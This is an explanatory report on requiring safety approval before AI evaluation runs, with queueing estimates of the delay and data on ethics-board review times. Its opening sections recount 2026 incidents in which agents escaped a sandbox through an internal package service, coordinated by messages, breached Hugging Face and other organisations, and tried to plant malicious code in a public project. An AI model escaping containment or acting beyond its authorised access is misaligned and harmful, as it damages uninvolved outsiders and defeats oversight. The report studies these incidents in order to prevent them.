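# Safety approval before AI evaluation runs: when it causes delay, and how standing protocols reduce it

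## Why evaluation runs are being held for safety approval

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves in a given situation. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and some governments run their own, because the results help them decide how much protection the public version needs. Many evaluations are harmless because the model only answers questions, which a program then marks. In others, the model is given a computer, some tools and an instruction to break into another machine. In several of these break-in exercises in 2026, AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) attacked people and organisations that had no part in the test. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all stopped tests when they found out, and the two companies restarted theirs only under tighter conditions. One condition is prior approval, which means a test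 may not start until a named person or body has agreed to it.

### Runs, sandboxes and safety cases

An evaluation run is one execution of a test on a model in a particular environment, with particular tools and permissions. Evaluators repeat runs hundreds or thousands of times because a model can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. An evaluation campaign is a set of runs that share a model, an environment and a purpose.

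The tests that went wrong in 2026 were all cybersecurity tests, which usually take the form of capture-the-flag challenges. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes this format in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Evaluators give the model a fictional scenario, hide a piece of secret information (the flag) on another machine, and tell the model to retrieve it by whatever method it can find. Anthropic began with 40 such challenges in February 2025. By July 2026, its staff had to search through 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet.

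Evaluators generally run these challenges with reduced safeguards, without the refusals and filters that the public version of the model has. The filters, called classifiers, automatically read what goes into and out of the model and block, for example, the writing of malware. If they stay on, the evaluator measures the filters and learns little about what the model could do for somebody who had got round them. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident gives this as the company's reason for switching them off, since it wants to estimate maximal capability and designs the safeguards from that estimate. Switching them off makes the tests much riskier. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a model's tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure during such a test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs inside the ordinary ChatGPT set-up.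 The nature of the tests adds to the risk. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that cyber evaluations reward persistence and ingenuity in getting round obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times, so even a rare kind of misconduct has many chances to appear.

With the filters off, safety depends mostly on containment. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model under test from reaching other systems, but it is seldom completely closed. OpenAI's sandbox gave each run its own container with a command line, a programming language and a browser, and controlled network access separately. Some runs had no internet access, while others could fetch web pages or install software through an internal service because their tasks required it.

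*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the practice to safety-critical industries. For an evaluation run, the context is the test itself, so the written argument would have to state what the model could reach from inside the sandbox, what it might do there, what would stop it, and what evidence supports each claim.

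### What happened in 2026, and what a review could have caught

In July OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and use a software flaw. The sandbox gave agents no direct internet access, but it let them install software from an internal package service that could reach the internet. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and escaped the sandbox through it. Between July 11 and July 13, while looking for answers to their tasks, they compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it with Hugging Face the next day.

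A reviewer who read the plan for these runs would have found much to object to. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed among themselves during the incident came from those 198. An unsolved task may still be solvable, and a hard test should include tasks that no model can do yet, so the reviewer would have had to ask whether anyone knew a solution. On many of its training runs, OpenAI used monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not use them on these evaluations. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had in place by late August, after the incident, would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running in July. The plan could not have shown the flaw in the package service, because nobody knew about it, even though OpenAI had tested and validated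 the sandbox.

OpenAI did have a natural occasion for a review in this case. In late May an internal team had seen agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27 an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later heavy agent activity knocked out the package service, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it knew of, and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. The new breakout began on July 8. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the messages between agents, so an approver with the same information might well have approved the restart. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI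 asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, so the earlier events have had little outside review.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Irregular, an outside firm that builds cyber tests, supplied the environments. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them with it. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought access was possible, or about one in 23,500. This rate does not measure how often a model strayed when the connection was actually open. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts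 and found nothing else as serious.

A modest check before the tests would have helped. Anthropic names validating every internet path as one such measure, and believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. Someone reading the task descriptions could also have noticed that the prompts did not state which systems were in scope and that one fictional target shared its name with a real website. In two of the incidents, the model turned to the internet after it had trouble reaching its assigned target.

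The models' conduct would have been much harder to judge in advance. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the training that should make a model act as its developers intend). It has since revised that view, and now finds that the models were reckless in pursuing the task and that their reasoning leaned towards treating the real internet as a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was real. Nothing in its pre-release audits had suggested misbehaviour this severe. A safety case that relied on the model to recognise a real target and stop would therefore have been wrong, and the approver would have had no test result showing this.

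The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, deliberately left internet access on during an exercise in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which staff tested seven models on two simulated networks with the developers' cyber classifiers off. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI's staff ended all the runs within an hour of the first security alert and have found no resulting harm.

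AISI's set-up gave agents internet access, which a reviewer would have seen on the first page of any plan, and no agent escaped from the sandbox. The reviewer might not have objected to that access. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. An approver who asked only whether the set-up was customary would have approved it. Other defects were easier to catch. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the runs live, and the instructions did not tell agents to leave outsiders alone. Fixing the prompts would not have been enough, because some agents behaved the same way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

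### Four things an approver can approve

"Approval" can mean several things, and the workload depends heavily on which one is meant. An approver can be asked to approve a single run, with a specific model, task and set of permissions, or a whole campaign, so that one decision releases hundreds of runs. The approver can also certify an environment, meaning the sandbox with its network rules and tools, which evaluators can then use for many campaigns. Approval can also cover a training run, in which the developer changes the model as it goes, often by reinforcement learning (rewarding the attempts that succeed). AISI's July exercise would have needed 122 approvals if each run were approved separately, up to fourteen if each model on each network counted as a campaign, and two if AISI had certified only the networks.

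Published rules are firmest about training runs. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI states that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an aspiration for now. Each of the senior leaders who review the document can veto the run, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. OpenAI said that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Training is relevant to testing, since the agents behind the July breakout came from a model whose training had overlapped with the first, improvised exchange of messages. But approving the training run would not have established whether the ExploitGym tasks had solutions.

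Anthropic froze its production training environments for about a month in April 2026, after new ones began arriving faster than its systems could vet them. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before entering another training run. OpenAI took a similar step after July, covering tests as well as training. It paused research-cluster work in which a model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A workload here is a computing job, so the closest equivalent in testing is a campaign. This was prior approval in practice, though OpenAI adopted it as part of a recovery.

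The most detailed rules for evaluations are Anthropic's, which it follows itself and now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Evaluators should verify the sandbox's configuration before each evaluation begins, which by default means confirming that there is no internet access. They should also have the model try to break out under close supervision, and confirm that each challenge has a solution. Because an evaluation may take thousands of runs, Anthropic advises doing the break-out testing at length before the first run, so it is in effect a check on the campaign and its environment. The evaluator carries out these checks, and Anthropic does not ask for a written argument that a second person must accept. AISI will now require staff to justify internet access, and it is adding checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route.

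OpenAI's broader frameworks instead require approval when a model moves from one stage to the next. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's own employees, and another before release. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, company leaders approve the safeguards for deployment, and a model that reaches "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with Californian and European law in mind, applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

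None of these documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI requires an approved safety case for every evaluation run, so such a rule is best treated as a proposal. Anyone who cites it as existing practice is probably conflating OpenAI's guidelines for training with Anthropic's checks for testers.

### Whether a dangerous test should wait

Nobody knows what a new model can do until somebody tests it, and developers use the results to set the public safeguards. Holding a dangerous-capability test therefore leaves the developer, and anyone it might warn, knowing less than they could. A hold can also stop safety work. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that a significant number of workloads were still paused until staff had moved them to more secure environments, and that safety and alignment work would move first, so the hold had evidently stopped some of that work too. Pausing can also put a developer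 at a competitive disadvantage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards.

Some of the pressure for speed appears to come from release dates, a less respectable reason to hurry. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), reports that months before the July breakout, two OpenAI employees warned executives that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The report is based on messages the newspaper saw and on employees who spoke anonymously. If the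 account is right, a later release would have left time for both the monitoring and the tests.

Evaluation runs can also affect outsiders whose systems the model reaches. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed that a Claude model had been in their systems. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Anthropic writes that a test without safeguards is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. On that view, a tester who cannot yet show containment should not start, however useful the result would be.

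The case for waiting depends largely on what happens to the model in the meantime. If it sits unused until the test is done, delay wastes time and money. If employees are already using it, or its release date is fixed regardless of the results, delaying the test leaves a possibly dangerous model in use without anyone knowing, so there is also a safety reason not to wait. The two sides disagree more in principle than about particular tests. Checking for an open connection or an unsolvable task takes far less time than dealing with the consequences of missing one, and hardly anyone defends skipping these checks. A longer review of the paperwork would not have exposed the hidden software flaw in OpenAI's package service, but monitoring during the run could have limited the consequences. In many evaluations, a model only answers questions, with no tools or network access. Waiting for approval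 of these runs would delay the results without protecting anyone, because the runs put no outsiders at risk.

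## Estimating how long runs will wait for approval

Before adopting a prior-approval rule, a laboratory can estimate the delay it will cause. The estimate depends mainly on how many submissions reviewers receive each week and how many they can finish. A submission is whatever reviewers examine as one item, such as a single run, a whole campaign or an environment. According to queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, waits stay short while reviewers have time to spare, then lengthen very quickly as their time fills up. A team that is keeping up easily can therefore fall weeks behind after a modest rise in submissions.

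### Arrival rate, capacity and utilisation

The arrival rate, λ (lambda), is the average number of submissions per week. Review capacity, μ (mu), is the number that reviewers could finish in a week if they always had one to work on. Two reviewers who each keep 20 hours a week free and need four hours per submission have a capacity of 10 submissions a week. The four hours should include questioning the evaluator and writing the decision. Utilisation, ρ (rho), is the share of capacity that incoming work takes up, or λ divided by μ. At six submissions a week, these reviewers have a utilisation of 60%.

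Little's law connects the size of a backlog with the length of the wait:

$$L = \lambda W$$

Here L is the average number of submissions waiting and W is the average time each one waits. The law holds for any review order, even if arrivals are irregular, as long as the backlog neither grows nor shrinks over the long run. It is useful once a system is running, because counting the waiting submissions is easier than timing each one. If nine submissions arrive each week and 18 are waiting on an average day, the average wait is two weeks.

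Before the rule is in force there is no pile to count. John Kingman's approximation, published in 1961, fills the gap by estimating the wait from the workload:

$$W_q \approx \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{c_a^2 + c_s^2}{2} \times \tau$$

W_q is the mean wait before a review begins, and τ (tau) is the mean time a review takes, which equals 1/μ. The symbol c_a measures how irregular the gaps between arrivals are, and is their standard deviation divided by their mean. The symbol c_s is the same ratio for review times. If a submission arrived exactly every four hours, c_a would be 0. If c_a is 1, the gaps typically differ from their mean by as much as the mean itself.

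The first fraction usually matters most. It is 1.5 when utilisation is 60%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Submissions have to wait even when capacity exceeds demand, because reviewers can't use idle time on Monday to review submissions that arrive on Thursday.

Kingman's approximation assumes that one reviewer, or a team working as one, takes submissions from a single queue in order of arrival. It also assumes that the gaps between arrivals are independent of one another, that review times are too, and that λ and μ stay constant long enough for the averages to settle. Utilisation must be below 100%. The approximation is most accurate when reviewers are almost fully occupied, which is also when delay matters most.

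### Ten reviews a week

Suppose the reviewers can clear 10 submissions a week, so a review takes 0.1 weeks, or half a working day, on average. Suppose also that submissions arrive at random at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long. In this model, the simplest for a queue, c_a and c_s are both 1, so the middle fraction equals 1, and Kingman's formula is exact.

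| Submissions a week | Utilisation | Mean wait before review | Mean time to decision | One in 20 takes longer than | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 0.15 weeks | 0.25 weeks | 0.75 weeks | 0.9 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.9 weeks | 1 week | 3 weeks | 8 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 1.9 weeks | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 18 |
| 12 | 120% | keeps growing | keeps growing | keeps growing | grows by 2 a week |

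If reviewers can finish 10 submissions a week and six arrive, each waits less than one working day. At nine a week, the wait is six times as long, and at 9.5 it roughly doubles again. At 12 a week, the backlog grows by two every week, so after half a year 52 submissions are waiting and a new one waits more than five weeks. An overload like this led to Anthropic's freeze on training environments in April 2026.

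An evaluator with a deadline should look at the slow cases as well as the mean. In this model, one submission in 20 takes about three times the mean or longer. At nine submissions a week, that is about three weeks or more, which would be a long wait for a test needed before a release.

Irregular arrivals lengthen the wait. Evaluators tend to submit in bursts, because several teams want to test the same new model in the same week. If c_a is 2 instead of 1, the middle fraction rises to 2.5, and the mean wait at nine submissions a week goes from 0.9 weeks to about 2.25. More uniform reviews shorten the wait. If every review took exactly half a day, it would fall from 0.9 weeks to 0.45. Raising capacity from 10 to 11 reviews a week instead would reduce it to 0.41.

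The wait also depends on how reviewers divide the work. If two reviewers share one queue and can each finish five submissions a week, the mean wait is close to what the formula gives for a single reviewer with a capacity of 10. With nine arrivals a week, submissions to the pair wait 0.85 weeks on average. If one reviewer takes only cyber tests and the other only biology tests, neither can help when the other is busy, and the mean wait rises to 1.8 weeks even when arrivals split evenly. If six of the nine submissions concern cyber, the cyber reviewer gets more work than they can finish and the backlog keeps growing, although the team's utilisation is still 90%. A laboratory with few specialists should therefore do the calculation for each specialism.

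### Returned submissions and monthly meetings

So far each submission has needed one review. In practice reviewers send some back because information is missing or a safeguard is too weak, and the revised version has to go through review again. Suppose eight new submissions arrive each week and the reviewers return a quarter of whatever they see. The eight produce two second reviews, half a third review, and so on:

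$$\frac{8}{1-0.25} \approx 10.7 \text{ reviews a week}$$

If reviewers can do ten reviews a week and return a quarter of submissions for revision, they approve only 7.5 a week. With eight new submissions a week, the backlog grows by half a submission a week. Without returns, the same eight submissions would wait 0.4 weeks on average. Even a return rate of one in ten doubles that to 0.8 weeks for each pass through the queue, not counting the time the evaluator spends on the revision.

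The calculation assumes that a second review takes as long as the first. If reviewers look only at what has changed and need half the time, the load drops to the equivalent of 9.3 full reviews a week, just within capacity. Preventing the returns would be better. If many submissions are returned because the evaluator left out the network settings, a form that cannot be submitted without them saves reviewers more time than it takes.

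A committee that meets on a schedule adds a delay that doesn't depend on workload, so hiring more reviewers won't shorten it. If the committee meets once a month and submissions arrive evenly, they wait about two weeks on average, even if every decision is made at the next meeting. If members want the papers a week before the meeting, the average rises to about three weeks. With weekly meetings and without that deadline, the average would be half a week.

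When the committee meets monthly, a submission it sends back has to wait another month, even though it may need only a small correction. With a quarter returned each time, this adds about a week and a half to the average wait, bringing it to more than three and a half weeks, not counting the time added by the papers deadline. The agenda can also become too long. Six submissions a week make about 26 items per monthly meeting, which would take over four hours at ten minutes each.

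### Approving campaigns instead of runs

How a laboratory defines a submission affects the arrival rate far more than anything else it can adjust. At 10 reviews a week, reviewing the 122 runs of AISI's July exercise one by one would take about twelve weeks. Reviewing them as fourteen campaigns would take a week and a half, and reviewing only the two networks would take a day.

The gap is wider for larger programmes. The 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched come to about 1,800 a week even when spread over a year and a half. That is 180 times the capacity in the example, and no realistic amount of hiring would make up the difference.

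A campaign takes longer to review than a run because the reviewer must consider everything that may vary within it. Suppose an evaluator plans 600 runs a week in three campaigns of 200, and each campaign takes a full working day to review, twice as long as a submission in the example. The reviewers can then handle five campaigns a week, so utilisation is 60% and the mean wait is 0.3 weeks, or a day and a half. Reviewing one week's runs individually would take the same reviewers 60 weeks. Even if near-identical runs took only five minutes each, reviewing 600 would take 50 hours a week, more than the 40 hours that the two reviewers have. They would also probably miss a fault in the four-hundredth run.

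The saving depends on how the rule treats changes. If every change of tools or network access counts as a new submission, a campaign that changes four times needs five reviews. The same issue arises with new versions of the model, which a developer may swap in during testing. A laboratory that counts only planned campaigns, and not amendments, will underestimate its arrival rate. Approving whole campaigns also makes a mistake more serious, because one wrong decision can release hundreds of runs.

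### Reviewing while the environment is being built

Review causes no delay if it finishes before the evaluators are ready to start. Call the time from submission to decision R, and the time the evaluators still need for their own preparation P. The delay is whatever part of the review outlasts the preparation:

$$D = \max(0,\; R - P)$$

If an environment takes two more weeks to build and the review takes one, D is zero. In the worked example, if evaluators submit with two weeks of building left, hardly any submissions would delay their tests at six arrivals a week. At nine a week, about 14% would, and the average delay over all submissions would be 0.14 weeks, compared with a full week if the evaluators had submitted only when everything was ready. At 9.5 a week, more than a third would, and the average delay would be about 0.7 weeks. Early submission therefore removes most of the delay when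 the queue is moderately busy, but less of it when the queue is close to its limit.

For this to work, the evaluators must settle the parts of the plan that the decision depends on before they start building: which machines the model can reach, which tools it has, what it has to do in the tasks and who will watch. The reviewers should see the network design first, because the evaluators may have to rebuild it if the reviewers object after a week. The evaluators can't collect some evidence, such as the result of a supervised attempt to break out, until the environment exists. That part of the review has to come at the end, but it can be short if the reviewers have already agreed to the rest.

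A laboratory can also gather some evidence without waiting for a specific test. OpenAI continuously has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from its research systems, or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. An evaluator who uses those systems can cite the latest results in a submission, but a test that adds a new tool or opens a new route would need new evidence.

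When evaluators run an existing test on a new model, they have nothing to build, so P is close to zero and the whole review time is delay. Standing protocols are designed for this case, which is common around a release, when evaluators run the same suite on one version after another.

### How much time evaluators have

A week's wait for approval may matter little to an internal research project, but it could use up all the time an outside evaluator has with a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of pre-release access for outsiders, from none, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. As far as Charnock and colleagues could tell from public information, no company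 had given evaluators more than that. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

Those windows are already tight without an approval step. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests. They can often find only the obvious problems.

Testing time varies a good deal from case to case. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list miclchen compiled from public documents, reports that METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three weeks on the evaluation. METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 earlier that year. In 2026 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for eight days, and AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour,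 gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken a significant amount of time to develop. The list relies on an AI model's research with spot checks, so anyone who needs an exact figure should check the original document. Many developers don't publish the length of access, so these cases may not be typical.

Suppose an evaluator with one week of access submits a test on the first morning. At nine submissions a week in the worked example, about 37% of such submissions would still be undecided when access ended, and many of the rest would leave only a day or two for testing. For an evaluator with three working days, the wait is a nuisance even at six submissions a week, because the average decision takes a day and a quarter and about one submission in eleven gets no decision in time. A monthly committee would meet too rarely for one-week access, since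 fewer than one in four such windows would contain a meeting. An evaluator with 20 business days could absorb a one-week wait but would lose a quarter of the window.

Outside evaluators can avoid much of this wait by submitting before they receive the model, since they often know their tasks and tools in advance. The approval would then also have to cover later versions of the model. According to miclchen, Apollo received one version of Opus 4.6 on January 24 and a second on January 26. If each approval applied only to an exact version, Apollo would have had to submit again before most reviewers had started on the first submission. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a model may change significantly during a 20-day window, so an approver has to decide how much the model can change before it needs a new approval.

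The developer can instead let the release date move. If the evaluator's window starts when approval arrives, waiting for approval delays the release but does not shorten testing. OpenAI accepts delay of this sort, stating that its new safety cases and its demand for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour slow its releases.

### A fixed testing period before internal use

Some proposals would guarantee time for safety testing by delaying other uses of the model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers file a short fingerprint of each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) with an auditor. For at least X calendar days afterwards, the company could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90, because more capable models have begun to show problems that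 take longer to find, such as those that appear when many agents work together or a task runs for a long time.

The developer could keep training the checkpoint in the meantime. annawang considered a stricter rule that would also block developers from training the next checkpoint, but rejected it partly because it would encourage them to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. The proposed rule would apply only to models that exceed a minimum level of capability and are substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release a named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

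Anthropic has since announced that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that the delay could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). The wait is meant for more than testing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems without human involvement) among five principles for legislation, separately from testing and auditing.

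A fixed waiting period is easy to plan around because its length doesn't depend on how many other people have submitted something. It also reverses the order that prior approval imposes, since the tests can start at once while ordinary use of the model waits. But if a laboratory adopts both rules and lets the tests queue for approval inside the fixed period, some tests may still be undecided when it ends. At nine submissions a week in the worked example, roughly 24% of tests submitted on the first day would still be undecided after ten calendar days (about 1.4 weeks), and about 14% after 14 days. If the rule counted only calendar days, employees could then start using a model before anyone had been allowed to run its most hazardous tests. annawang mentions the alternative of ending the wait when some condition is met. Making completion of the tests that condition would prevent this, but the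 length of the wait would then be as uncertain as the queue.

### When a backlog is predictable

Below about 80% utilisation, an estimate from Kingman's formula can still be useful when its inputs are off by a fair amount. If a laboratory expects six submissions a week and gets 5% more, the mean wait rises from 0.15 weeks to 0.17. If it expects 9.5 and gets 5% more, the long-run mean rises from 1.9 weeks to almost 40. Few laboratories could forecast their submissions that closely, so when reviewers are close to capacity, a laboratory can learn little from the estimate except that it needs more review capacity.

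A nearly full queue is also harder to predict because it recovers slowly from disturbances, such as a reviewer's illness. In the simplest model, the queue takes about two weeks to settle back towards its average when six submissions arrive each week, about nine months when nine arrive, and about three years at 9.5. In three years the laboratory will have changed its models, its staff and probably its rules, so although the table's long-run average of 1.9 weeks is correct, nobody is likely to observe it. The actual wait in any given month could be far shorter or far longer.

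Delays are easier to forecast when reviewers are clearly overloaded. If 12 requests arrive each week and reviewers can handle 10, the backlog grows by about two a week, and the laboratory can work out when it will become intolerable. The forecast holds only while people behave as before. Evaluators who face a five-week queue may drop tests, submit early to reserve a place or mark everything urgent. Reviewers under pressure may read less carefully, which can shorten the queue but makes the reviews worse.

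A laboratory can also calculate the delay from a planned surge in advance. Suppose 30 submissions arrive together before a release, on top of the usual six a week. If reviewers handle ten a week, the last of the 30 waits almost three weeks for its review to begin. Clearing the extra work takes about seven and a half weeks, because the backlog shrinks by only four submissions a week. If the usual load is nine a week, clearing it takes about 30 weeks. A laboratory that knows its release date can borrow reviewers for that month or ask for the submissions earlier.

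An incident is much harder to plan for. After OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026, many workloads needed a decision at the same time, and the people best able to judge them may well have been busy with the investigation. When requests rise as review capacity falls, the formula no longer applies because it relies on steady averages. The best available estimate is then the number of workloads waiting divided by the number staff are clearing each week, recalculated as both numbers change.

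A laboratory that already reviews some of its tests can estimate λ, μ and the return rate from a few months of its own records. A laboratory adopting prior approval for the first time has no such records and would have to start from the times that review bodies in other fields have measured.

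## What the records of review bodies show about delay

Hospitals, software companies and the US aviation regulator have long required approvals, and people have measured some of the delays. These records offer a rough check on the queue estimates. Waits are longer when workloads are heavy, but much of the delay comes from causes that the queue formulas leave out. Often the reviewers had already read the submission and were waiting for the applicant's answer, another committee's decision or a repair.

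### How long ethics boards take

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most research on people before it starts. Riskier studies go to the full board, which decides at a meeting. One or two members can usually decide on low-risk studies between meetings, which is called expedited review. Some studies pose so little risk that they are exempt, and somebody only has to confirm that they qualify.

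Ten large review boards in the Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital system took an average of 112 days per review in a random sample of 277 studies. Experts had proposed a target of 60 days, and few of the boards came close. After allowing for the type of review, the slowest board took about 100 days longer than the fastest.

Some boards may receive harder studies than others, so comparing boards that judged the same study is more informative. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* followed two study plans through 34 German boards. No board objected to either plan, but the time to a final vote ranged from zero to 130 days, with a median of 38.5. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* reports a range of one to 303 days for a single study at 68 hospitals. Since the studies were the same, the variation must come from the boards or the local staff who dealt with them.

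*A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) looked for causes of delay in the records of 807 clinical trials at five University of California campuses. Approval took longer where each staff member handled more submissions, as queueing theory predicts. It was quicker where more of the staff held a professional certificate. Boards that met more often also tended to be faster, but the evidence was weaker. Three of the 15 committees handled 30% of the studies and produced 82% of the unusually slow committee reviews. The median review time was 57 days for those three committees and 28.5 days for the other twelve.

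These results agree with the queue model that waits grow with workload, but they cannot show whether waits rise as steeply near full capacity as the formula predicts. Caligiuri and colleagues counted submissions per employee and did not measure how much of the reviewers' time the work took up. They also did not measure the quality of reviews, so a fast committee may have been either efficient or careless.

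Caligiuri and colleagues also report that the median fell from 103 days in the first quarter to 62 in the third, which they see as a sign of what frequent feedback can do. Part of the fall is probably an artefact of how they selected trials. They included only trials that a board both received and approved in 2014, so a trial submitted in September could appear in the data only if its approval took four months or less. This rule excluded slow trials from the later months.

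### Whether expedited review was faster

At the ten VA boards, expedited reviews were 44 days shorter on average than full-board reviews. Exempt studies took about as long as full-board ones, though they should have been the quickest. The delay came from a separate Research and Development Committee, which also had to review them. Excluding that committee's time, exempt studies were 21 days faster than full-board ones.

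Other records show mixed results. *Characteristics and Causes for Non-Accrued Clinical Research (NACR)* gives figures for an American academic medical centre, and *Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies* gives figures for the World Health Organization (WHO) during an Ebola epidemic. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* covers one committee before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The table compares these with the 68 hospitals and an older record of 103 studies at a single VA centre.

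| Review body | Expedited | Full committee | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One VA centre, 2009–2011 | 85 | 131 | Median calendar days |
| American academic centre | 51 | 60 | Mean calendar days |
| WHO committee, Ebola studies | 17 | 18 | Median working days |
| 68 hospitals, one study | 30 | 25 | Median days |
| Kyrgyz committee, before the pandemic | 15.5 | 9.5 | Median working days |
| Kyrgyz committee, during the pandemic | 9.5 | 11 | Median working days |

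Expedited review was much faster at the VA, slightly faster at the academic centre and the WHO, and slower at the 68 hospitals. In most of these comparisons, the simpler studies went to expedited review and would probably have been quicker by any route, so the table may overstate how much time expedited review saves. The 68 hospitals all reviewed the same study, which avoids that problem, but those that chose expedited review may have differed from the rest in other ways.

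One plausible reason for slow expedited reviews is that members of a full board must read the papers before a set meeting date, while a member who decides alone can keep putting a file off. None of these studies tested that explanation. If it is right, a laboratory that creates a fast route for low-risk tests should give that route its own deadline and check that no second committee still has to review the same tests.

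### Waiting for the applicant

*Research ethics review at University Eduardo Mondlane (UEM)/Maputo Central Hospital, Mozambique (2013–2016)* reports one committee's records of how long each step took. Submissions waited an average of 16 days for the monthly meeting, close to the two weeks expected from a monthly schedule. The committee then took seven days to send its comments, investigators took 36 days to reply, and the committee took three more to approve. The whole process averaged 56 days, so more than half of it was probably spent waiting for investigators. Most of the delay would have remained even if the committee had doubled its reviewing staff.

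Slow replies can also explain the longest delays. At the single VA centre, investigators who were slow to make requested changes accounted for 80% of the extreme delays. The WHO committee worked quickly during the Ebola epidemic. It gave a first answer in about six working days, the WHO's own staff took about seven days to respond, and the committee gave final approval about six days after receiving the reply.

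The time spent waiting for applicants to answer questions is still part of the delay caused by approval, because the review raised those questions. Whether the time is wasted depends on what the questions uncover. A missing signature and a missing safeguard can each hold up a study for a month, and records of review times don't show which was the cause.

Boards return submissions far more often than the one in four assumed in the worked example. In Mozambique, more than 90% of protocols needed further information or a correction. *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees* found that in 1994 committees approved only 31% of submissions without asking for changes. The median time was 16 days for these submissions, 27 days when the committee wanted minor changes and 48 days when it wanted major ones.

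A laboratory with a return rate like the French one would need much more review capacity than its number of new submissions suggests. If eight submissions arrive each week and 69% need one further review, the reviewers face about 13.5 reviews a week. Even if the second review takes half as long, the work equals 10.8 full reviews a week, which is more than the reviewers in the example can do. They could keep up with about seven new submissions a week, with almost no time to spare.

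### One board for many sites

When a study runs at several hospitals, each may require approval from its own board. For one study at 43 VA clinics, staff spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months on ethics approval, or nearly 110 hours per clinic. Having a single board decide for every site should save much of that work, but it is less clear whether it also shortens the wait.

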